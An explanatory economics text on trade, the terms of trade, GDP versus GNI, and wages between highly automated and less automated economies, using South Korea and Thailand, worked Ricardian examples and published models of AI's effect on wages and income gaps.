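# Trade, Exchange Rates and Migration Between Automated and Non-Automated Economies

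## What an automation gap is and how trade is measured across it

An automated economy is one in which machines, including AI systems, do most of the tasks that people were once paid to do. In a non-automated economy, people still do most paid tasks, even if firms there buy some machines or rent AI services from abroad. The automation gap between two countries is the difference in the share of paid tasks that machines do.

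South Korea and Thailand are a convenient pair, although the labels "automated" and "non-automated" don't fully fit them. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country and about three times Thailand's share of AI users. Goods, AI services, capital, money and people all cross the border between them. South Korea sells chips and machinery to Thailand and buys rubber and electronic parts. AI services cross the border when, for instance, a Thai insurer pays a monthly fee for a claims system that runs in a data center near Seoul. Capital means ownership and credit, as when a Korean company builds an appliance factory in Thailand or a Thai saver buys Korean shares. Money covers the resulting payments, along with the profits and wages that people send home. Because the countries use different currencies, someone has to exchange baht for won or dollars. Thais also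 take jobs on Korean farms and in Korean factories.

### How large the gap is now

No statistical office counts the share of a country's paid tasks that machines do, so researchers have to measure the gap with proxies. The usual one for factories is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body, compiles it every year. *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas, gives the federation's 2025 figures as 1,066 in South Korea, 873 in Singapore, 469 in Germany, 323 in the United States, 193 in China and 64 in Mexico, against a world average of 152. That is roughly one robot for every nine manufacturing employees in South Korea and one for every 156 in Mexico.

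Robot density depends on what a country makes as well as on how far it has automated. Denmark has 352 robots per 10,000 factory employees and Finland 183, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), though Finland is not technologically backward. South Korea's lead owes much to its electronics and car industries, the two biggest buyers of robots, as the International Federation of Robotics noted in *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Singapore's density is high partly because it has few factory workers, which makes the number of robots per worker larger.

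Changes in the divisor also make robot density hard to compare over time. In its 2024 yearbook the International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world and put the global average at 162. Two years later it ranks China nineteenth and calls a global average of 152 a record. China is still adding robots, with 354,000 installed in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The newer Chinese figure rests on employment data from the country's economic census, and a larger count of workers is the most likely reason for the fall in rank. It is safer not to compare figures from different editions, including those behind South Korea's apparent drop from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025.

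Microsoft publishes the best cross-country series on AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, based on usage data from the company's own platforms, adjusted for device market shares, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 18.8 percent worldwide. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3 percent, and Thailand had 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which summarized Microsoft's second-quarter report. A Chinese report on the same data, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), puts the share at 28.8 percent in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 16.2 percent in the Global South.

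Microsoft describes this divide as widening. The gap between the northern and southern rates grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but the ratio of the northern rate to the southern one barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78.

The two yardsticks do not rank countries the same way.

| | Industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees, 2025 | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
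|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 40.6% |
| Singapore | 873 | 64.3% |
| Japan | 452 | 24.7% |
| United States | 323 | 33.0% |
| World | 152 | 18.8% |

A country can be ahead in factory automation and behind in office automation, or the reverse, and a single number for the automation gap between two countries would hide that difference. Japan ranks fourth in the world for robots but ranked 48th for AI use in the first quarter of 2026. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, ranks 21st for AI use, so a country can sell AI services without being among the top users of them.

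Both measures also fall well short of the definition. Microsoft's series counts a student who asked a chatbot one question the same as a company that has automated its whole call center. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the series, adds that it uses a regional average for some countries that lack data and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. AI use also does not translate evenly into output. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles that keep poorer countries from turning access into productivity.

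Full automation of a whole economy is hypothetical. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At a density of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, that implies roughly 330 million factory employees, and most people work outside factories. Today's automation gaps are partial, and theories about a complete gap extrapolate from them.

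### Comparative advantage and the terms of trade

A country has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make that good with fewer resources, such as hours of work, than another country can. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner would. Trade depends on comparative advantage, so a highly automated economy can still have reason to import even if it has an absolute advantage in nearly everything.

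Suppose South Korea makes both chips and shirts with less effort than Thailand, but its lead in chips is far larger. Korea then gives up more chips for each shirt it sews than Thailand does, so Thailand has the comparative advantage in shirts despite being slower at sewing them. With two goods, the country that gives up fewer chips per shirt must give up more shirts per chip, because the two ratios are reciprocals. The only exception is when the ratios are equal in both countries. Machines affect the pattern of trade when they change these ratios, which they can do without changing which country is more productive overall.

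How much each side gains depends on prices. The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports, usually expressed as an index that starts at 100. If the price of Thailand's exports falls by 10 percent and its import prices stay the same, its terms of trade drop to 90, and it has to export about 11 percent more goods to pay for the same imports. An automated country's terms of trade can fall too. If its machines make its exports very cheap, part of the benefit goes to the foreigners who buy them.

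### Output made in a country and income earned by its residents

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country's borders, whoever owns the equipment. Gross national income (GNI) is what the country's residents earn. It equals GDP plus the wages and investment income residents receive from abroad, minus what foreigners earn inside the country. The two are close for most countries, but the difference can grow when foreigners own the machines.

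A hypothetical Korean-owned appliance factory in Thailand adds 100 million baht a year to Thai GDP, of which 60 million goes to Thai workers and 40 million is profit. Thailand taxes the profit at 20 percent, collecting 8 million, and the remaining 32 million counts as Korean income. The factory therefore adds 68 million to Thai GNI. The owner then installs robots, and wages fall to 20 million while profit rises to 80 million. Thailand's tax revenue doubles to 16 million, but 64 million now counts as Korean income. The factory still adds 100 million baht to Thai GDP, but its contribution to Thai GNI falls to 36 million, before counting whatever the laid-off workers earn elsewhere.

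National accountants treat the Korean company's profit as income of the foreign owner even if the company leaves it in Thailand to expand the plant. The gap between the two measures also matters in practice. Foreign multinationals book so much profit in Ireland that its statistics office publishes a modified national income figure to better reflect what the Irish themselves earn.

Rented AI is recorded differently from foreign-owned robots. If a Thai bank pays a foreign provider 6 million baht a year for work that its clerks used to do, the fee is an import of services and reduces the bank's contribution to GDP. Profit on a foreign-owned robot in Rayong stays in GDP and is subtracted only in GNI. The difference between GDP and GNI therefore leaves out AI subscriptions, which are also a cost of foreign automation.

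### Saving, investment and the current account

The current account is the broadest common measure of a country's dealings with the rest of the world. It adds up net exports of goods and services, net income from abroad, and net transfers such as aid and family remittances. A Thai who works in Korea for one season still counts as a resident of Thailand, so the wages count as Thai income from abroad. After a year or more, the worker generally counts as a resident of Korea, and only the money sent home enters the Thai accounts, as a transfer.

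A short derivation ties this balance to saving. Output *Y* goes to household consumption *C*, government consumption *G*, investment *I* in things like buildings and machines, and exports *X* minus imports *M*:

*Y = C + G + I + X − M*

Let *N* stand for net income and transfers from abroad. National saving *S* is everything the country receives and does not consume, so *S = Y + N − C − G*. Putting the first equation into the second and moving investment to the left gives

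*S − I = X − M + N*

The right-hand side is the current account. A country with a surplus saves more than it invests at home and uses the difference to buy foreign assets or lend abroad. A country with a deficit invests more than it saves and covers the rest by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets.

Higher productivity therefore does not by itself create a trade surplus. In the table below, an economy doubles its output by installing machines. It has no income or transfers from abroad, so its current account equals its trade balance.

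| | Output | Consumption, private and public | Saving | Investment | Trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| After, with the old spending habits | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| After, with a rush to build more machines | 200 | 160 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| After, with owners who save more | 200 | 140 | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The last three rows have the same output but different trade balances. With the old spending habits, exports may well have doubled, but imports doubled too because people spent part of their extra income on them. If machines are so profitable that firms invest heavily in more of them, the automating country runs a deficit, and foreigners help pay for its machines. Those foreigners will then own some of the machines, and the profits will later count in their countries' GNI. A surplus appears only if saving exceeds investment, which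 could happen if automation shifts income toward rich owners who spend little of it.

The identity holds by definition, so it cannot show which of these rows a real country would end up in. It does show that a country can have the cheapest factories without selling more to the rest of the world than it buys. Surpluses and deficits also cancel out across the world, so two economies that trade only with each other cannot both run a surplus.

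### The real exchange rate and non-tradables

The ordinary, or nominal, exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. The real exchange rate is one country's price level relative to another's, measured in the same currency. Suppose a typical basket of goods and services costs 60,000 won in South Korea and 1,000 baht in Thailand, and a baht trades for 40 won. The Thai basket then costs 40,000 won, so the real exchange rate is 1.5 and Korea is 50 percent more expensive. Economists call a rise in this number a real appreciation. It can happen because the won gains value against the baht or because Korean prices rise faster than Thai ones, so a country with a fixed exchange rate can still have a real appreciation.

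Price levels can differ this much because much of what people buy cannot be shipped. Tradables are goods and services that can be sold across borders, such as chips, shirts and software. Non-tradables, such as haircuts, bus rides and apartments, have to be bought where they are made. If chips were much cheaper in one country, merchants would buy them there and sell them in the other until the prices came close together. It isn't worth flying from Seoul to Bangkok for a haircut, so the price of a haircut can stay several times higher in one city than in the other. Most theories of how productivity moves exchange rates start from this distinction between tradables and non-tradables.

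Automation also shifts the boundary between tradables and non-tradables. Bookkeeping and customer support once needed somebody nearby, or at least somebody who spoke the language, but a firm can now buy much of that work from a data center in another country. A bus ride in Bangkok remains non-tradable even if software drives the bus, but if the software comes from abroad, part of each fare leaves the country.

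## Comparative advantage when one side has machine workers

The English economist David Ricardo set out the theory of comparative advantage in 1817 for countries with human workers. He took as given each country's labor supply and the hours needed to make each good. If one country's workers are machines, his arithmetic still holds at any given moment, but both can change quickly, because factories can build more machines and software updates can speed up existing ones.

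### Garments for software

This example uses invented numbers for two economies that make only software and garments. In the automated economy, machines do all the work and need 0.1 machine-hours per unit of software and 1 machine-hour per garment. In the non-automated economy, people need 10 labor-hours per unit of software and 4 per garment. The example assumes that shipping is free and that neither machines nor people can move abroad.

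The machines are 100 times faster at software and 4 times faster at garments. But the automated economy gives up 10 units of software for each garment it sews. The non-automated economy gives up only 0.4 units, so it has the comparative advantage in garments and exports them.

The same numbers limit pay for an hour of human work, *w*, to between 1/100 and 1/4 of the value of a machine-hour. A garment sewn by hand costs 4*w* machine-hours and a machine-sewn one costs 1, so the automated economy imports handmade garments only if *w* is at most 1/4. Software written by people costs 10*w* and machine-written software costs 0.1, so the non-automated economy imports software only if *w* is at least 1/100. Outside those limits, one country would undercut the other in both goods and could sell without buying, which can't last.

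The price of garments in terms of software depends on demand and on the size of the two workforces. Suppose there are 1,000 labor-hours and 50 machine-hours, and everybody spends half their income on each good. People then sew 250 garments, machines write 500 units of software, and a garment sells for 2 units of software. An hour of labor makes a quarter of a garment, which buys 0.5 units of software, compared with the 0.1 units the same hour would have produced without trade. The automated economy gains in the same proportion, since a machine-hour of software now buys 5 garments and would have sewn only 1.

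### When the machines learn to sew

Progress in software production helps the non-automated economy. If the machine time needed per unit of software falls to 0.05 hours, the automated economy offers twice as much software for the same 250 garments. The price of a garment rises to 4 units of software, and an hour of labor in the non-automated economy buys 1 unit instead of 0.5.

Progress in machine sewing has no effect at first. As long as a garment takes more than 0.2 machine-hours, the automated economy keeps importing, because sewing the garment itself would mean giving up more than the 2 units of software it trades for one. A fivefold improvement, from 1 machine-hour per garment to 0.2, therefore leaves garment workers' pay unchanged. Beyond that point the machines start sewing too, and the price of a garment falls in proportion to the machine time it takes. At 0.1 machine-hours, a garment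 sells for 1 unit of software and an hour of labor buys 0.25 units. At 0.04 machine-hours, the automated economy gives up 0.4 units of software per garment, the same as the non-automated one, so neither gains from trade and an hour of labor falls back to buying 0.1 units.

| What each economy consumes | Non-automated: garments | Non-automated: software | Automated: garments | Automated: software |
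|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, machines slow at sewing | 125 | 50 | 25 | 250 |
| Trade, machines slow at sewing | 125 | 250 | 125 | 250 |
| Machines need 0.04 hours per garment | 125 | 50 | 625 | 250 |

The people in the non-automated economy sew as well as they ever did, and they have lost four-fifths of their software.

If the machines keep improving, trade resumes with the goods reversed. At 0.02 machine-hours per garment, the automated economy gives up only 0.2 units of software for each garment, so the non-automated economy now has the comparative advantage in software. Its workers export software even though a unit takes them ten hours and takes a machine abroad six minutes, because an hour of writing software buys up to 0.5 garments, compared with the 0.25 they could sew in that time.

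Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, gives an example in which the United States suffers this kind of loss. The United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000, Americans are on average ten times as productive, and people in both countries split their spending evenly between two goods. Free trade doubles real income per head in both countries, to 1.0 in the United States and 0.1 in China. Then Chinese workers become 16 times as productive in the good that Americans export. This makes relative costs equal in the two countries, so trade stops. Income per head drops back to 0.5 in the United States and doubles to 0.2 in China.

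Samuelson called this example overdramatic and added a milder one with three goods, in which trade continues and even grows. China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making and takes over the whole industry, which lowers Americans' real income by 20.63 percent. An automated economy whose machines become able to make a poorer country's exports is in China's position in this example, and the poorer country is in America's.

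He thought tariffs would often do the losing country more harm than good, so he did not recommend them. He also wrote that if trade died out because every country could make everything equally well, humanity should welcome it, even if the country that used to be the most productive ended up somewhat worse off. This is less reassuring when the country left worse off is the poorer one.

### Many goods and a moving border

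In a model with two goods, a country tends to keep its export industry or lose it. Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model*, replaced the two goods with a continuous range, ranked by relative cost. Each country makes the goods on its side of a borderline good, which costs the same in both countries. Which good is the borderline one changes with wages and technology.

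Suppose one machine-hour replaces 2 labor-hours in embroidery, 4 in garments, 15 in furniture, 40 in bookkeeping and 100 in software. If a labor-hour costs 1/20 as much as a machine-hour, the non-automated economy makes every good with a number below 20, so it exports embroidery, garments and furniture. If its hourly wage fell to 1/50 of the price of a machine-hour, it would regain bookkeeping.

The wage itself comes from the balance of trade. Let *L* be the labor-hours in the non-automated economy, *M* the machine-hours in the automated one, and *θ* the share of world spending that goes to goods made by people. Workers' income has to equal what the world spends on their goods:

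*wL = θ(wL + M)*, so *w = θ / (1 − θ) × M / L*

With half of all spending on garments, 1,000 labor-hours and 50 machine-hours, this gives 1/20, as before.

Dornbusch and his coauthors used the model to show that when the partner country gets bigger, the home country's relative wage rises and its people are better off. However, the higher wage causes the home country to lose the industries where its cost advantage was smallest, and its share of world income shrinks. If the partner instead becomes more productive by the same percentage in every industry, the home country also loses some industries but gains overall, because its relative wage falls by less than the cost of its imports.

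Uneven progress shrinks the gains from trade when one country catches up mainly in the goods where it used to lag, because the two countries' relative costs become more alike. Dornbusch and colleagues considered a low-wage country that copies a high-wage country's technology. They found that the high-wage country can lose, and must lose if relative costs become identical. If machines are 100 times faster than people at everything, there is as little reason to trade as if they were exactly as fast.

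How much a country gains from trading with an automated economy depends on how uneven the machines' abilities are and on which goods they get better at making next. For example, a breakthrough in chip design makes a country that exports garments richer, but a good sewing robot may make it poorer.

### Can the whole country end up worse off than without trade?

In every example so far, the losing country's income falls to what it would be without trade, but no lower. In 1939, Samuelson argued in *The Gains from International Trade* that some trade is better than none, even though nobody can prove that free trade is the best policy.

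At world prices, competing firms choose the most valuable output the country can produce, which is worth at least as much as what it would produce without trade. If trade balances, the country can spend the full value of that output, so it can buy everything it would have consumed without trade. In the garment example, 1,000 labor-hours without trade make 125 garments and 50 units of software. At 2 units of software per garment, that bundle is worth 300 units of software, and the 250 garments the country sews when it trades are worth 500.

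The proof assumes perfect competition, constant returns to scale (twice the inputs make twice the output) and no distortions, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013). It also assumes that residents own the land and machines in their country and that productivity is the same whether or not the country trades. Any of these assumptions can fail, and automation makes some of the failures more likely.

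**Wage floors.** Suppose a law or a union contract keeps the price of an hour of labor at 1/20 of a machine-hour after machines become able to sew a garment in 0.04 hours. A handmade garment then costs 0.2 machine-hours, and handwritten software costs 0.5. Both are five times the price of the machine-made versions, so both industries close and the country has nothing to sell. If the border were closed, the same people would still make their 125 garments and 50 units of software. If the floor is set in local currency, a fall in the currency can make their labor competitive again, but only if workers accept more expensive imports. Models of imported AI services build on the same failure of wages to adjust.

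**Foreign ownership.** Suppose a country's output is worth 100 without trade, of which 70 goes to workers and 30 to foreigners who own the farmland. Trade raises the value of output to 110, but it increases demand for land, so rent rises to 50 and wages fall to 60. GDP rises by 10, but national income falls by 10 because the rent goes abroad. *National Welfare in an Open Economy* (1980) sets out the conditions under which freer trade makes a country poorer in this way.

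A country that specializes through trade can miss out on learning in other industries, because people get faster at work they do every day. Suppose that after twenty years without trade the country would have needed only 5 hours to make a unit of software. If it spent those years sewing for export, it still needs 10 hours once machines can sew, so an hour of work brings in 0.1 units instead of 0.2. It earned 0.5 units an hour while it exported, so whether it lost overall depends on how long that period lasted. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare treat increasing returns, where a bigger industry is more productive, as a much more serious problem for the theory than decreasing returns.

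The proof of gains from trade concerns what the country as a whole can afford, so some people in it may still lose. The gains could be redistributed so that nobody is worse off, but Vanderbilt University's lecture slides *Why the quotation marks?* (2018) describe that redistribution as a thought experiment and note that real compensation would itself use up resources. Glick and Lozada (2025) go further and argue that economists should not call a gain in total output a gain in welfare when the compensation is only potential. Samuelson made the same complaint in 2004, asking why anybody should accept the argument without evidence that governments had made the transfers or would make them.

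None of this means that a country would do better by closing its border. But even where the floor holds, it guarantees only that workers are no worse off than if the country had never traded. That is little comfort to garment workers who could buy 0.5 units of software last year and can buy 0.1 this year.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

The no-trade floor may also be too low to live on. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage identifies who should do which job, but Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that it is consistent with any wage, including one that doesn't buy enough food.

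Copying machines does not hurt workers in the garment example, at least at first. When machines need a full hour per garment, raising the number of machine-hours from 50 to 100 means a garment sells for 4 units of software and an hour of labor buys 1 unit. With 250 machine-hours, a garment sells for 10 units and an hour of labor buys 2.5. At that price, the automated economy does equally well sewing its own garments or importing them, so any further machines split their time between both goods and pay stops rising. An hour of sewing is then worth a quarter of a machine-hour, which is the machine time it saves. In a survey of the Ricardian model, Deardorff describes this case, in which one country makes both goods. That country neither gains nor loses from trade, so all the gains go to its partner.

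If an hour of sewing pays a quarter of the rent on a machine-hour, it pays $1 when the rent is $4 and 10 cents when cheap copies bring the rent down to 40 cents. Garments and software also become ten times cheaper, so workers can still buy as much of them. But food needs land, and if machine owners want the same land for data centers and solar panels, a day's food may still cost $2. That takes two hours of sewing at the old wage and twenty at the new one.

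Barnett argues roughly that machines can multiply but land and energy can't, so each additional worker, human or machine, eventually adds less. In a world with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people die and labor becomes scarce again. With machine workers, the lowest sustainable wage is the cost of running a machine. Barnett expects technological progress to outweigh these diminishing returns for years, perhaps for a long time, and puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These guesses concern only wages, and people could still live well on dividends or public benefits.

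*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a related result with a formal model of a single economy. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, or compute, and that the amount of compute grows without limit. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, pay for each skill converges to the cost of the compute needed to replace it. That cost is measured at the task that takes the most compute, among those that people with the skill can do. People whose jobs are not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs.

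The quarter of a machine-hour in the garment example is the same ceiling. With many goods, the job where the machines have the smallest lead sets the ceiling. In the ranking above, that job is embroidery, where an hour of human work would be worth half a machine-hour.

In this model, labor's share of income goes to zero as machine compute grows, even though wages don't. If all human work is equivalent to 1 unit of compute and the machines have 9, workers get at most a tenth of total income, and if the machines have 999, they get at most a thousandth.

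Restrepo also explains why Ricardo's principle doesn't imply that some essential jobs will be left to people. If machines did one set of tasks and people did the rest, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's would not, and the shortage of human output would stall growth. It is therefore worth using some machines on every essential task. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialize, and that a large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price.

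The model also implies that total wages in the AI economy can't be lower than they were before AI. Restrepo reasons that workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as people did before. He concedes that this fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. Barnett's forecast depends on the opposite expectation for the long run.

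A country is a better version of that zone than a group of workers could set up, because it has its own land and can keep some of it for food whatever foreigners offer. But the protection belongs to whoever controls the land. If a country leases its fields to data centers, a landless garment worker there has no zone to withdraw to.

People whose abilities differ from the machines' can do better than the average worker. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine people and AI. In the model, a worker with the same abilities as the AI can earn no more than the cost of one machine, because that is what the firm saves by hiring them. People who are better at coordinating others can earn more, even if the AI is better than them at every productive skill. In one simulation, as the AI improves, the coordinators move into teams of machines and keep their jobs while the other people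 drop out of work, and wages fall for both groups.

### Replies from scarce computing power

If computing power stays scarce, there won't be enough of it for machines to do every job. The economics newsletter Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example. A gigaflop of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, and a human doctor can provide one worth $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. On this view, the amount of compute doesn't matter, because a richer society always finds valuable new uses for it.

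The argument is correct within its assumptions, but the example depends on engineering work bringing in $2,000 per gigaflop of compute. If companies add compute until the next engineering job brings in only $700 per gigaflop, a patient can pay $700 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 and gain $300. The human doctor's appointment is worth less than $300 to the patient, so the doctor can't compete even by working for free and has to look for another job. To keep the price of compute from falling this way, new uses for it have to appear at least as fast as new compute does, which might happen but isn't ensured by comparative advantage.

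The Noahpinion essay adds that people are safe only if AI is limited by something they don't need themselves. Chip-making capacity meets this condition because people don't need chips to live. If the limit is energy or land, the essay compares people to horses, which lost out when the land and care they needed became more valuable in other uses. It therefore suggests legal limits on the resources that data centers can take.

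In May 2026 the economics website Econlib published a reply to Restrepo that argues from the physical limits of chips. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Today's transistor gates sit about 48 nanometers apart and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometers wide, which the reply says leaves room for only a 140-fold improvement in density. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the 140 is a ratio of lengths while transistors cover an area, chips shrank little during the two years of the 280-fold fall, and companies can also make more chips. The reply argues more convincingly that each fall in price has so far increased demand for compute, and that data centers still need land and electricity.

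Another answer is that wages may approach their limit only over centuries, which would make that limit a poor guide to what a Thai garment worker will earn in 2040. On the podcast Empiricrafting, the hosts accepted that labor's share of income would fall a long way but found it implausible that it would reach zero in any finite time. One host put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after human-level AI than they are today at 71 percent, up from 70 percent before he read Restrepo's paper.

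### What the non-automated economy could still sell

Once machines can make any manufactured product, the safest exports are things they can't reproduce. Most of these are natural resources, and the income from them goes to their owners.

Minerals are the simplest case. Machines need copper and lithium, and a country with deposits can sell to the highest bidder. But deposits run out, and an automated mine pays few wages. Higher prices also encourage buyers to recycle or switch materials, and in some models of automation, resource prices fall for a time as robots get cheaper.

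Energy is harder to move. Gas and oil travel by ship, but solar and river power can be exported only as far as the cables reach. A country with plenty of sun can instead host data centers and sell them power, but its own households then compete with them for electricity. Noahpinion notes that something similar has happened with water, where farm companies take most of the Colorado River and nearby households sometimes run short.

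Land can't leave the country, so foreigners buy the use of it for server halls, solar panels or crops. Rent can support a whole population if the state owns the land or taxes it well. A long lease at a low price gives away the increase in the land's value, and leased fields no longer grow food for local people.

Tourism employs cooks, guides and hotel staff, whose labor a country sells along with its beaches and temples. Richer foreigners can afford more trips, but their vacation time is limited and the best beaches fill up. Restrepo lists hospitality among the jobs that may stay with people because growth doesn't depend on them and they would be costly to automate. On his account, these jobs could offer steady work, but their pay would have a ceiling.

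The last export is work that customers value because a person did it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. A print made by a human was worth 44 percent more to them if it was the only copy rather than one of many, compared with 21 percent more for a print made with AI. Imas expects richer consumers to spend more of their money on things like live performance, teaching and care, where the human is part of the product.

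A poorer country can sell most of this work to foreigners only in person. A singer in Bangkok can stream a concert to Seoul, but a nurse or a masseur has to travel there or wait for Koreans to visit. Imas is optimistic only about rich countries, whose rising incomes can pay for the shift, and calls the outlook for countries that depend on commodity exports potentially more worrying. In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell doubted Imas's optimism even about rich countries. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, he wrote, and still spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors keep creating other things to buy.

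## Terms of trade and national income when robots get cheaper

The garment example took the number of machines in each country as given. Real firms choose how many machines to install, and a robot that replaces a worker saves more money where workers earn more. Progress in robotics can therefore make a rich country much richer and do little for a poor one, even if both can buy the same robots at the same price. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), economists at the International Monetary Fund, built a model around this point in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* They found that better robots widen the income gap between rich and poor countries and can make the poor country poorer than before. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) also found a widening gap in the version published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*.

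### Why firms in rich countries install more robots

In the simplest version of the model, a rich region and a poor region make the same good from ordinary capital, workers and robots. "Robots" here means AI and any other machine or software that can replace people. A region's output *Y* is

*Y = A · K^0.35 · H^0.65*

where *K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and trucks, and *H* is the work that people and robots do together. *A* is total factor productivity, which measures how much a region gets out of the same inputs. It is a catch-all for institutions, infrastructure and know-how, and it is the only thing that differs between the two regions. The work *H* combines *L* workers and *Z* robots:

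*H = [e^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − e)^(1/σ) · (b · Z)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

*b* is the productivity of a robot, and *e* sets the weight of workers in the mix. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how strongly firms switch from workers to robots when workers become more expensive relative to robots. If wages rise by 1 percent and the cost of robots stays the same, firms use 1 percent more robots per worker when *σ* is 1 and 3 percent more when *σ* is 3. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes a simple product, and workers and robots keep fixed shares of income even when their prices change.

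A firm gets the cheapest mix by adding robots until another dollar buys as much extra output from robots as from workers. With a yearly wage *w* and a yearly cost *r* for each robot, this happens at

*Z / L = ((1 − e) / e) · b^(σ−1) · (w / r)^σ*

Both regions have the same *e* and *b*. They also have the same *r*, because investors move their money across the border until robots earn the same return on both sides. Dividing the rich region's equation by the poor region's leaves only wages:

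*robots per worker in the rich region / robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage / poor wage)^σ*

If wages are 10 times higher in the rich region, it has 10 times as many robots per worker when *σ* is 1, 100 times as many when *σ* is 2 and 1,000 times as many when *σ* is 3. Robots take the same share of income in both regions only when *σ* is 1. When *σ* is higher, they take a larger share in the rich region, so it gains more when robots improve.

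The argument therefore depends on *σ* being above 1, and the evidence on its size is rough. Across 43 countries in 2010, 1 percent higher manufacturing wages went with about 1.65 percent more robots per worker, which implies about 45 times the robots per worker at ten times the wage. Changes over time within countries suggest a *σ* near 3 when Alonso and colleagues leave out Iran, Argentina and Greece, where real wages had fallen sharply, but barely above 1 when they include them. Part of the pattern may reflect what countries make, as it does with South Korea's robot density. Alonso and colleagues call the figures a rough guide and run the model with values from 1 to 3.

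### What happens when robots become twice as productive

Alonso and colleagues set the model's starting income per head in the rich region at 15 times the poor region's, the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. They assumed that robots earn 4 percent of the rich region's income. Ordinary capital earns 35 percent in both regions, which leaves 61 percent for the rich region's workers. In the poor region, robots also earn 4 percent if *σ* is 1, but only about 0.3 percent if it is 2 and 0.02 percent if it is 3.

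In the main experiment, the productivity of robots, *b*, doubles in both regions, and households then have as long as they need to build more robots and ordinary capital. In a second version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers and make skilled workers more productive. Skilled workers, those with more than a secondary education, are 30 percent of the workforce in the rich region and 2 percent in the poor one.

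The table gives the long-run change in output per head. Alonso and colleagues report the rich region's gains of 39 and 23 percent, and the other figures come from solving the equations with their parameters.

| | One kind of worker: rich region | One kind of worker: poor region | Two kinds of worker: rich region | Two kinds of worker: poor region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 1 | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% | +4.7% |
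| *σ* = 2 | +14.5% | +0.9% | +12.6% | +0.7% |
| *σ* = 3 | +39% | +0.15% | +23% | +0.1% |

With one kind of worker and *σ* at 3, the income ratio between the regions grows from 15 to almost 21. Firms in the poor region can also buy the better robots, but they buy few because their workers are still cheaper.

Cheaper robots can raise output by 39 percent, even though robots initially account for only 4 percent of income, because people keep investing. The rich region ends up with five and a half times as many robots, their share of income rises to 16 percent, and ordinary capital grows along with output. Wages there rise by about 12 percent in the long run, but labor's share of income falls from 61 to 49 percent.

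The gains are smaller with two kinds of worker because robots and skilled workers complement each other, and the number of skilled workers is fixed. As firms add robots, skilled workers become scarce and expensive, which makes further robots less attractive. At *σ* = 3, skilled wages in the rich region rise by 23 percent, while unskilled wages there fall by about 5 percent. Unskilled wages in the poor region hardly change.

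Both versions have only one good, so the poor region has no export whose price could fall. Its long-run output rises a little in every case, but can dip along the way if its savers move their money into the rich region's robots. Those savers then earn income from abroad, so the poor region's national income ends up higher than its output.

### How cheaper robots can shrink the poor region's economy

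The third version of the model adds a second good, which introduces terms of trade. Skilled workers earn 35 percent of the value of one good, which could stand for machinery, and 25 percent of the other, which could stand for clothing. The poor region has few skilled workers and makes only clothing, while the rich region makes both goods. Robots again replace unskilled workers, and both robots and ordinary capital are a kind of machinery.

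When robots become twice as productive, firms need fewer unskilled workers for the same output. If *σ* is high, unskilled wages fall. Clothing uses more unskilled labor and robots than machinery does, so its cost and price fall by more. The poor region sells clothing and buys machinery, so its terms of trade get worse.

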